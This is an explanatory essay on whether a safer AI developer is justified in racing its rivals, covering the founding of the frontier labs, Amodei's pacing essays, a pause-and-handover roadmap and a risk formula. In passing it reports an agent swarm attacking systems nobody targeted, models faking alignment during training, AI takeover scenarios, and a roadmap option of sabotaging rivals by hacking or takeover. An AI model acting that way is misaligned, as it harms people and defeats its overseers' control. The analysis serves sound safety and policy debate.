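# Does being the safer AI developer justify racing and hard competition?

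## What is the argument, and who has made it?

People in the field call the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the handful of companies that build them, the frontier. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and xAI, which Elon Musk launched in 2023. Several of the people who run frontier companies have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, yet they compete to build it. One reason they give is that somebody will build it anyway, so it is better for the world if a careful company does. By this reasoning, a careful company does good by staying ahead, and moving fast and competing hard start to look like part of its duty.

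The companies compete most visibly for money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash", and notes that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, talks of a total market worth $30 trillion. The larger prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a Stanford audience that he expected AGI around 2030, give or take a year (McDowell, 2026). He guessed that it would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He also called the contest between the companies perhaps the fiercest there has ever been, and "pretty life or death for them". Under that pressure companies race, meaning that they speed up their work to reach some capability before their rivals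 do.

One reason to think AI dangerous is that developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and training does not guarantee that a system will pursue what its makers wanted. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on this problem. Hagy (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who were to lead the team, admitted that nobody had a way to control a superintelligent AI or stop it going rogue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed loss of control alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had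 asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2023 blog post that Hagy quotes that a misaligned AI could do "grievous harm to the world", and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could too. The second fear is about who controls the technology, so it applies even if the AI works exactly as designed. The two fears support different versions of the argument.

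### The premises

Written out in the voice of a developer, the argument runs like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. Who builds it first makes a large difference to how things turn out.
3. We are safer than the others who might get there first, or we mean better.
4. We can stay ahead only by moving fast and competing hard.
5. So we may move fast and compete hard.

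Founders seldom state the whole argument in one place. One of the plainest statements of it comes from someone who no longer believes it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written about three months after quitting Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) grants that the company began from a sincere premise. For anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, Zarkesh writes, "there is a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead."

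Outsiders have also made the argument. In 2022, Scott Alexander argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten that if safety campaigners tried to shame AI companies into slowing down, the companies most likely to respond would be those that took safety seriously, among which he counted DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those three slowed, they would lose their lead (the time by which one developer is ahead of the next) to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether campaigners would rather see OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook reach it in 2044.

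The first premise, "Somebody will build it", is a forecast that doesn't specify when. Alexander acknowledged this, adding that the true dates might be 2030 and 2060, and that thirty more years of safety research could change everything. So the premise can be true even if one developer's speed makes the world lose decades of that research. How much time is lost depends on how rivals respond when one developer speeds up, and on whether the leading developers could agree to slow down together.

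Premise 2 is also factual, and people who know the field well disagree about it completely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds of a bad outcome depend on how carefully developers train, inspect and hold back their models, and rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies that any team using present methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If that is right, it hardly matters who comes first. A developer's safety edge can be defined as the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds very powerful AI first, minus the chance if the developer does. If those chances are 20 percent and 15 percent, the safety edge is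 5 percentage points, and one still has to ask whether that is enough to make up for the danger that racing adds.

Premise 3 combines a factual claim and a moral one. The factual claim, "We are safer", is about the safety edge, and evidence could in principle settle it. It raises the questions of whether a company can stay safer while it races and whether it can reliably judge its own safety. The moral claim, "We mean better", is about what sort of future is worth having. It concerns the values gap, which is how much worse the future would be, by the developer's own standards, if a rival succeeded safely in its place. This claim depends heavily on how far the rivals' values really differ. Both claims are comparative, which flatters the developer, because a company can be the safest in its industry even when the risk of catastrophe is high. The same page from Yudkowsky and Soares's site complains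 that observers grade Anthropic "on a curve", and it attributes to Amodei an estimate of 10 to 25 percent for the chance of a civilization-level catastrophe.

Premise 4 is a factual claim about the AI business, and acting on it takes staff and money that a safety-minded developer could use for other things.

The remaining step, to the conclusion, is moral. It needs an unstated premise, roughly that a developer may do something that lowers the total risk even if it creates some of that risk itself and other people bear it. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, draws a comparison with the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. They too had plausible arguments that they were allowing a smaller horror to prevent a larger one. Saunders would rather people follow rules that still work if they are mistaken, because it is hard to tell from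 the inside whether a race is worth winning or is "hubristic self-delusion".

### Existing, speeding up and fighting dirty

Supporters and critics of this argument often conflate three claims that need different amounts of support. The most modest is that being safer justifies a developer in working at the frontier at all. A stronger claim is that it justifies speeding up to get or stay ahead. The strongest is that it justifies treating rivals harshly, for example by trying to damage them.

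A developer could defend its existence without appealing to speed, for example by publishing safety methods that others copy or giving governments honest information. Amodei makes this sort of case in his November essay, arguing that Anthropic's existence should leave the overall risk lower than it would otherwise be, partly through a "race to the top" in which good practice spreads by example. He denies that the phrase means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he admits a tension, because the strategy "works better if you are the leading company" and "being ahead also accelerates the field".

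The claim to speed needs premise 4, and it also needs the safety edge to be large enough to outweigh any haste the speed causes in other developers. Zarkesh describes how a company can slide into this claim from the modest one. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) at all, then settled on staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to favor pushing towards recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024 and so did not see the early steps from inside. But Zarkesh also credits Anthropic in the same letter with sacrifices for the sake of restraint, such as delaying its next big training run, which makes the account harder to dismiss as a grudge.

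Justifying harsh treatment of a rival takes a further argument, since a developer can race without harming its competitors. It has to be true that hurting this particular rival makes the world safer and is a permissible way to do so. Accusations of harsh treatment are already familiar. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accuses Musk of a campaign of harassment meant to slow it down and help xAI. Because OpenAI and Musk are opponents in litigation, this is weak evidence about his motives.

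### DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis said at Stanford that the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and worried early on about its safety. Alexander guesses, noting that he is speculating, that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place under cautious leaders, who could then take their time checking their work because nobody would be racing them.

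Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, supports the guess. In passages quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought a "singleton", a single project with no competitor, offered the best chance of safe AI, and pictured a band of elite scientists in a secluded research centre. Alexander quotes Hassabis as saying that the best course near superintelligence might be to pause and have the world's greatest minds study the system in minute detail. In other words, he meant to slow down while ahead and use the time for safety work. At Stanford in 2026 he still described a version of this plan, saying that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and accepted that it might arrive ten years later.

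This was the argument in its mildest form. It hardly needed premise 4, because a project without competitors has nobody to outrun. But the project needed everyone else to stay out, and it needed enough computing power. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, mainly because, according to the reviewer, Google credibly promised to provide that computing power. Musk had also tried to buy the company, but Hassabis turned him down.

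### OpenAI

The sale to Google gave OpenAI's founders their reason to start a lab. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get startup-like pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange is in the record of Musk's later lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

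Those few lines contain most of the argument: AI is coming regardless, it matters who gets there first, and the wrong party is ahead. Altman gave no reason that evening to think that someone other than Google would be safer. A month later he did, describing a mission "to create the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment, "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". So the case against Google was largely about concentrated power, which is closer to a difference in values than to an advantage in safety.

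Musk gave a more personal reason. On the witness stand in April 2026, he said that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had once called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Musk had told much the same story about Page in 2023, before he sued, but we have only his word for it. His fear of DeepMind is better documented. In a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that "if they win, it will be really bad news".

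To DeepMind, OpenAI's founding looked like a betrayal. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans, and then, in Mallaby's words, used them to "double-cross" Hassabis. Mallaby likens this to the biblical Fall for believers in the singleton.

Premise 4 came up almost immediately, in discussions of OpenAI's budget. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted them to announce $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and later told them that "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI published these emails during its dispute with Musk, as Fortune (2024) reported, so the selection serves OpenAI, though the words are Musk's. OpenAI says that by 2017 its founders had begun to worry that AGI would cost more than a charity could raise,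 and that they discussed adding a for-profit arm.

The founders then used the argument against each other. In September 2017 Sutskever, writing also for Brockman, told Musk that the proposed new company would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so he thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk replied that he had had enough. He left in February 2018, and the charter that OpenAI adopted that year promised, among other things, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In the email, Sutskever took Musk's stated wish not to control AGI at face value but doubted that it would last if the company succeeded, and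 the same doubt applies to any developer that asks to be trusted because of its current intentions.

In May 2026 the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI decided that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The dismissal left the case's central questions unanswered (Michigan Public, 2026), including whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

### Anthropic

In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, with Amodei as chief executive. Alexander describes the pitch as an "even-more-safety-conscious alternative". Anthropic soon raised $580 million, most of it, he says, from people persuaded by the safety case. Amodei's later account of the founding includes premises 2 and 3. He says that the risks depend on the choices of the people who build AI, and that a company that chose well could lower them for the whole industry, but he doesn't name a rival.

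Zarkesh argues in the letter that much of Anthropic's justification for pushing the frontier is that it does not trust others to lead the race, "especially" Altman and OpenAI. The letter is testimony about the company from 2024 to 2026, so it cannot show what the founders thought when they left OpenAI. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the schism between the two firms for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

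### xAI

Musk launched xAI in July 2023, after earlier recommending a halt to AI development. Explaining the reversal in a live audio event, he said that AGI was going to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator has little influence. He said a participant could build "a competitive alternative that is hopefully better" than DeepMind or OpenAI. He also said that OpenAI, which he had co-founded as an open, nonprofit counterweight to Google, was now "super closed source and frankly voracious for profit" (Hawley, *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*).

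His grounds for premise 3 were weak. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and truth-seeking, because such a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence. This was conjecture about a machine that did not exist, and his company was only days old. He also said that because xAI was privately held, it was free of the market pressures that push companies in questionable directions. As the LessWrong reviewer points out, he has since merged xAI into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

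Musk wanted several competitors rather than one careful leader, since "competition makes companies honest". That is close to the opposite of what Hassabis had hoped for in 2010, but the same premises can support both positions. Rivals have also used them to justify racing each other, and whether both can be right depends on whether they claim a safety edge or a values gap. A safety edge is a matter of fact, so xAI and OpenAI cannot each hold one over the other, and if both race on that ground, at least one is mistaken. If they race over a values gap, neither has to be mistaken, because each can correctly judge that the other's success would be worse by its own values.

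Hassabis, who wanted no race, now runs one of the companies in it. "We're only one actor in this now," he said in remarks that Fortune (2026) published, counting five or six other leaders as well as the Chinese laboratories. Recent versions of the argument rely heavily on China. Amodei insists in his November essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first. OpenAI's founding documents, however, are about Google, and Musk's case for xAI was about Google and OpenAI. The LessWrong reviewer concludes that Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China, and suspects that China is mainly a rationalization. That may be too harsh on people who sincerely fear China getting ahead. But that fear gives the American companies a reason to stay ahead as a group, and doesn't by itself give any of them a reason to beat the others.

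## What is the strongest case for a safer developer at the frontier?

Amodei gives the fullest recent defence in his two essays on pacing, published in September and November 2026. In the first, he writes that a company that declines to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, while one that builds too fast is reckless. He cares a great deal about the benefits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anthropic's answer was a "middle way" of building carefully, still succeeding as a business, and so getting other companies to compete on safety.

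The benefits of powerful AI support this argument less than they seem to. If somebody will build it whatever Anthropic does, then somebody will also supply the cures, and Anthropic's absence would at most delay them. So the argument depends mainly on Amodei's other claim, that a careful company changes how everybody else builds. In November Amodei added that well-made AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. That gives a careful company a reason to have strong models of its own, whatever its effect on rivals.

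### The race to the top

Amodei's race to the top works in several ways. When Anthropic publishes a safety technique, other companies can adopt it. When it publishes a detailed analysis of its models' risks, the public can better oversee the industry. And when a responsible practice wins it staff, customers or good press, rivals have a selfish reason to match it.

He gives the most detail about staff. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of something responsible the company did. He asks each of these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate the effect because it works through many separate decisions.

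The mechanism is attractive because it can work even if nobody at the rival company cares about safety, as long as good researchers are scarce and some of them keep going elsewhere for the same reason. But it should work best on practices that are easy to name and easy to adopt. A company would readily publish a risk report to keep its recruits, but it may prefer to lose them if keeping them means giving up three months of progress. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises a smaller worry, that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they expect it to like, which would give the companies they turned down a false idea of what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

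Amodei has a stake in the claim that rivals copied Anthropic's practices, so his word doesn't settle whether they did. But one of his sharpest critics accepts part of it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably led some of its competitors to improve their safety practices in ways they otherwise would not have.

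CA23 also grants that commercial success is "extremely useful for policy influence". Companies that oppose a safety rule usually say that it would ruin them, and a legislator can answer by pointing to a successful company that already follows it. Amodei gave SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, as an example in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic. He said that Anthropic played a key role in passing the law when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that the company had argued for a stronger version (reply reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

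A company can also use its influence for its own benefit. One of Calvin's complaints was about a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. So the policy argument requires the company not only to succeed but also to keep asking for rules that burden it, even as it gains more to lose.

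The exchange with Calvin also best shows what Amodei offers as proof of good faith. He listed decisions from the past year that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin gave opposing examples, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team to design the company's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that this was ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. Given his strategy, he is right, since a company cannot stay at the frontier without such spending. But this also makes it hard for outsiders to tell from Anthropic's spending whether it is racing in order to raise standards.

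### Does the careful company have to be first?

According to Calvin's list, Anthropic remarked after a White House accord on superintelligence that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei also counts this among the things the company could have handled better, and his own claims are milder. In a footnote to the November essay, he says that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. In his reply to Calvin, he says that its forces are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier, and that he has learned this lesson repeatedly. But a company can be at the frontier without being first, since several companies are there.

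Mowshowitz objects, based on the footnote, that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to higher standards, and drawing its rivals into both. This might be worth it if Anthropic's standards were good enough to make superintelligence safe, but he thinks they are "still woefully inadequate". He also argues that a company can raise standards from second or joint first place, so Anthropic could keep most of its good influence on standards while doing less to speed up the race to superintelligence.

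The reply has to be that the extra influence a company gains from being first outweighs how much its lead speeds up everyone else. Amodei supports the claim about influence from experience but doesn't estimate the effect on other companies' speed. First place seems to matter most for customers, who tend to buy the best model and whose money makes a careful company look like a success worth copying. It matters less for research, because a company a few months behind the leader still has models with nearly all the same faults. For recruiting, a company only needs to be attractive enough that people turn down its rivals, and Amodei dates his story about recruits from Anthropic's founding, when it was clearly not the leader.

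Anthropic seems to have once held a view like Mowshowitz's. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a commenter reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to stay close enough to the front to keep its research relevant, but not to lead, because that would speed up the race. This is hearsay, but Amodei said something similar on the record. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes an old podcast interview in which he said "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead" and that companies should not try to build models far bigger than those of other organisations. A defender can say that Anthropic has since learned how much more influence a leader has, but the less flattering explanation is that it reached the front and then found reasons to value being there.

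A company that has fallen behind could also try to make the leader safer. *Ten people on the inside*, a post by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a world in which an irresponsible company leads. It proposes that responsible companies further back should perhaps focus on safety research that the leader can adopt. The leader may well not use this research, but a company that wants to stay ahead has a motive to believe that, so it should look for evidence, for instance by checking which of its published techniques rivals already use.

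### Spending the lead

Only the leading company can slow the frontier down by itself. If it stops, the frontier stands still until another company catches up, whereas if the company in second place stops, the leader keeps improving the most capable AI at the same pace. This is the best reason for a careful company to want first place in particular, and it underlies the second version of the defence, in which a developer gets ahead and then uses its lead to do safety work.

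CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control. On this reading, it will then pause and use its lead for alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. After that, it will complete the intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement, and gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that permanently removes the danger from everyone else's AI. Amodei's essays contain no such plan, and he describes the race to the top as something else.

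He explains why slowing down might be worthwhile now when it was not before. In 2023, when campaigners called for a pause, he asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of the day could barely act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, and slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine". He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment.

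The same reasoning suggests that a leader should stop as late as it safely can. The draft research notes known as the AI 2040 alignment roadmap work out such a plan in detail, and *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes them. The plan is for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, whose managers would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. The company keeps going until its AI could, if suitably aligned, take over both AI research and ongoing work on AI safety. It then stops making its systems more capable, uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough for that work, and hands the work over. It has to keep some of the lead back because the AI systems that take over will also need time to proceed carefully.

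The gain from pausing depends on how much safety work AI can do. If a company's models double the output of its safety researchers, a three-month pause yields six months' worth of ordinary work, and if they multiply that output by ten, it yields thirty months' worth. The larger figure holds only if people can check the results as fast as the models produce them. The roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the limit at about the point where it proposes stopping, and gives this as a reason for not pushing on to still more capable systems.

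Even after a successful pause, the company still has competitors who are about to catch up. The roadmap lists four ways to deal with them. The company could find an alignment method with so little overhead that rivals adopt it, which would repeat the race to the top with much higher stakes. It could stay ahead of everyone permanently. It could get governments to stop the others or make them use the safe method. Or it could sabotage them, and the examples include hacking rival projects and taking over the world. The first and third options would leave other people some say in what happens. A company that pauses can't know in advance which of the four it will need, so anyone who endorses using the lead to pause has to consider sabotage too.

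CA23 grants that Anthropic's strategy is one of very few fully worked-out plans for reaching existential security, a condition in which humanity no longer faces a serious risk of destroying itself. A detailed plan can still be a bad one, but since few others have been worked out, anyone who wants the careful company to drop out should be able to say how the world would become safe without it.

### How long a lead?

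CA23's most damaging objection is its estimate that, on present evidence, Anthropic will end up with less than one month of lead that it could use up.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) helps put that figure in context. It sorts possible futures by how much political will there is for safety and how much time that provides. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years. In Plan B, the United States government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has two to nine months to use, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, where there is no real will. These are one researcher's guesses, but they clearly point to greater risk when there is less will and time. A lead of under a month is shorter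 than even Plan C assumes, and the roadmap, which was written for leads of up to a year, calls a misaligned AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of its own plan.

One reply from defenders is that the lead might grow, because the first company to reach recursive self-improvement could pull away. The gap in capability could certainly widen, but a rival that is a month behind and follows the same path will still reach each stage a month later, however fast progress becomes, so the time available for a pause stays the same. The lead in time grows only if the first company improves faster than its rival does at the same stage, perhaps because it has more computing power.

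A more promising reply is that a company can use a short lead to get a longer one. The roadmap treats this as a priority throughout. The company could use powerful AI to demonstrate the dangers to governments or to develop technology for checking whether other countries are keeping to an agreement. A month might be enough to change a president's mind, even if it is far too short to solve alignment. That would turn Plan C into something closer to Plan B. But this strategy depends on how governments react when the company asking for more time has just built the most dangerous system.

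Amodei's own reply is, in effect, to stop relying on the lead. He wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, with government help, and says coordinated pacing would give developers time without making them give up commercial advantage. This is surely the better way to gain a year or two, but it weakens the case for being first, because a company in second place can join a slowdown as well as the leader can. The leader's consent matters more, though, since no slowdown works without it.

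The value of a lead also depends on how hard the safety problem is. If ordinary practice is enough to make the first very powerful AI safe, a careless rival's AI will be safe too, and the pause gains nothing. If it takes two years of concentrated work, a careful company with a six-month lead fails like everyone else. The lead changes the outcome only when the problem is too hard for the careless developer but easy enough for the careful one to solve in time. That range is fairly wide with a nine-month lead and narrow with a three-week one. This simplification treats safety as all or nothing, when each month of work might lower the risk a little, but it explains much of the disagreement about Anthropic. Mowshowitz says that the company looks great to people who think the problems are difficult "but within the range of what Anthropic’s approaches can solve". He says that things look grim, whoever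 leads, to people who think the problems are well beyond that range.

CA23 makes two more concessions about the case where alignment is easy. It grants that Anthropic's strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But then the pause is pointless, and a safer developer has hardly any advantage in preventing loss of control. The case for being first would then depend on who ought to hold the power that AI brings. CA23 allows for that too, on the ground that modern humans "are not that moral", which plausibly motivates Anthropic to gather power for itself. This is an odd argument in the company's favour, because Anthropic is also run by modern humans.

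In the remaining concession, CA23 considers it obvious that Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in "prosaic" ways, meaning the everyday misbehaviour of present systems. If so, premise 3 has some support from a critic, at least for today's models and against one rival. Amodei doesn't rely much on this comparison. Writing about the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside computer systems, he says that similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

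### Knowing when to stop, and stopping

The plan also fails if the company continues past the point at which it should have paused. CA23 and the roadmap place that point differently. CA23 interprets Anthropic's plan as going as far as it thinks it can while keeping control. The roadmap's default is to stop as soon as AI is capable enough to take over the research, even if the company could control something stronger, and to go further only in special cases, such as when handing over the research looks too dangerous. It also recommends stopping earlier if methods of control start to fail, or if the company's lead is long enough to allow it. All of these rules require the company to measure what its AI can do and how well its controls work while both are changing quickly.

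Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a procedure that could provide part of the answer. Researchers audit a model several times during its training, using many methods at once. If they find signs of misalignment, such as the model only pretending to share its makers' aims, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. They continue until the model is well aligned "as best we can tell", or until they have failed repeatedly in consistent ways, in which case they change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

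This is better than hoping that somebody will recognise the moment when it comes, because it gives the company a way to discover that it is wrong. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But the procedure sets no limit on how many times the researchers can fail before they must give up. If the audits miss some kinds of misalignment, trying again until a model passes may eventually produce a model with faults of those kinds. A company with rivals a few weeks behind will also feel some pressure to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

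The remaining requirement is a willingness to stop. The roadmap assumes it, but predicts that in practice companies will increase capabilities too quickly and pass the important thresholds without any deliberate decision. The general reason, according to Joe Benton (2026) in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, is that competition makes all frontier companies underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Zarkesh describes this pressure inside Anthropic, where staff needed very strong reasons for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind, and the belief that the world needed Anthropic in front made compromises on safety easier to justify. If that is right, the argument for getting a lead makes a company less willing to use that lead to stop.

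Anthropic has also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, a change that Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility. But it has delayed its next big training run until at least January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), so it is willing to give up some time voluntarily. The harder decision would come near the end of a pause, if the safety work were unfinished and a rival were about to overtake the company. The roadmap discusses letting that happen and putting everything into safety research that the new leader might use. It describes it as quite possible that people will look back on this as the obviously right choice, and quite unlikely that any chief executive would allow it.

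## How large must a safety edge be before racing lowers the risk?

A company that races to keep a more careless rival from overtaking it is assuming that being overtaken would be more dangerous than hurrying. A rough test of that assumption needs only four numbers. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer builds very powerful AI first, and R the chance if its rival does, so that the safety edge is R − r. Let D be the increase in the careful developer's chance of finishing first if it races. Let d be the risk that racing adds, whoever wins, because everyone has less time for safety work.

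Suppose the developer has a chance p of finishing first without racing. The total risk is then p × r + (1 − p) × R. If it races, its chance of finishing first becomes p + D, and r and R both go up by d. Subtract the old total from the new one and most of the terms cancel, including p, which leaves d − D × (R − r). So racing lowers the total risk only if

D × (R − r) > d

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose racing raises the developer's chance of finishing first from 50 to 75 percent, which makes D 25 percentage points. If r is 10 percent and R is 12 percent, racing lowers the total risk by a quarter of the two-point edge, or half a point, before counting the risk added by haste. If haste adds more than that, racing raises the total risk. If R is 40 percent, the edge is 30 points and the break-even is 7.5 points. Haste could then add 5 points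 of risk whoever finishes first, and racing would still lower the total from 25 percent to 22.5.

A small safety edge is not enough because racing helps only when it changes who wins, which happens here one time in four. The rest of the time, either the careful developer would have won anyway or the rival still wins, so racing adds risk without any benefit. Even if racing turned certain defeat into certain victory, it would do harm if it added more risk than the developer's entire safety edge.

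Rearranging the formula gives the edge that a developer needs, which is anything above d divided by D:

| Risk that racing adds | Edge needed if D is 10 points | Edge needed if D is 25 points | Edge needed if D is 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 1 point | 10 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 2 points | 20 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 5 points | 50 points | 20 points | 10 points |

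Developers who argue for staying ahead talk mostly about how bad their rivals are, which is a claim about R. They also need to say how much their speed improves their odds of staying ahead and how much danger it adds, because a safety edge of five points can be more than enough or useless depending on those two amounts.

### When racing uses up the edge

So far racing has added the same risk to both developers. This is generous to the careful one, because it has more precautions to drop. Let racing add a to the developer's own risk and b to its rival's. Racing now lowers the total only if

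D × (R − r) > (p + D) × a + (1 − p − D) × b

The right-hand side is the average added risk, weighted by each developer's chance of winning the race. If the rival's risk is again 12 percent, and haste adds three points to the careful developer's risk and one to the rival's, both rise to 13 percent. This eliminates the safety edge and raises the total risk from 11 percent to 13. If the rival's risk is instead 40 percent, and racing doubles the careful developer's risk from 10 percent to 20 without changing the rival's, the total risk stays at 25 percent, even though the rival is still twice as dangerous.

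The formula also shows that a front-runner has less reason to race than a developer in the middle of the field, because a developer's own carelessness matters more the likelier it is to win. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 LessWrong post that grew out of work with Nuño Sempere, makes this point with a version of the test for small changes. It divides the proportion by which a developer lowers its chance of building safe AI by the proportion by which it raises its chance of winning. The result should be less than the share of expected value that the developer would lose if its rival won. Suppose the two developers' values are equally good and the developer's own risk is 10 percent. It would lose about 2 percent of that value if a rival with a 12 percent risk won, and a third if the rival's risk were 40 percent. So to become a tenth likelier to win, it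 could give up about 0.2 percent of its chance of building safe AI in the first case and about 3 percent in the second.

The post also considers a reckless rival that puts everything into speed. The careful developer's chance of winning rises steadily as it cuts safety, reaching 50 percent when it is as fast and as unsafe as the rival. A commenter corrected the post's original answer, and the author agreed that the developer should cut safety only while its chance of winning is below 25 percent. A developer that starts with a 10 percent chance should give up three-eighths of its safety edge to reach 25 percent, while one that starts at 30 percent should give up none.

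In this model, the required safety edge is the same however reckless the rival is. Beating a more reckless rival is more valuable, but copying it sacrifices more safety, and the two effects cancel exactly. Real trade-offs won't be so neat. Still, the model accounts for something people tend to overlook when they talk about beating a reckless rival, which is that winning doesn't improve safety if the developer behaves like its rival to win.

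### What would rescue the argument

A very reckless rival helps the case for racing, as the 40 percent example shows, provided that the careful developer can stay ahead without copying its recklessness. But the gap between their risks has to be large, and it can be small even when the rival is very dangerous. If R is 90 percent and r is 88, the edge is two points, the same as with 12 and 10.

A close contest also strengthens the case for racing, because a little extra speed can then change the odds of winning a lot. In the extreme case, where whoever puts slightly more into speed is certain to win, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. The LessWrong post starts from such a model and finds that developers race to cut safety. It then shows that this pressure comes largely from the all-or-nothing outcome, and weakens once the slower developer has some chance of winning by luck. But a close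 rival can reason the same way. If it speeds up just as much, D falls to zero and the added danger remains, so the case for racing depends heavily on how much one developer's speed makes the others speed up.

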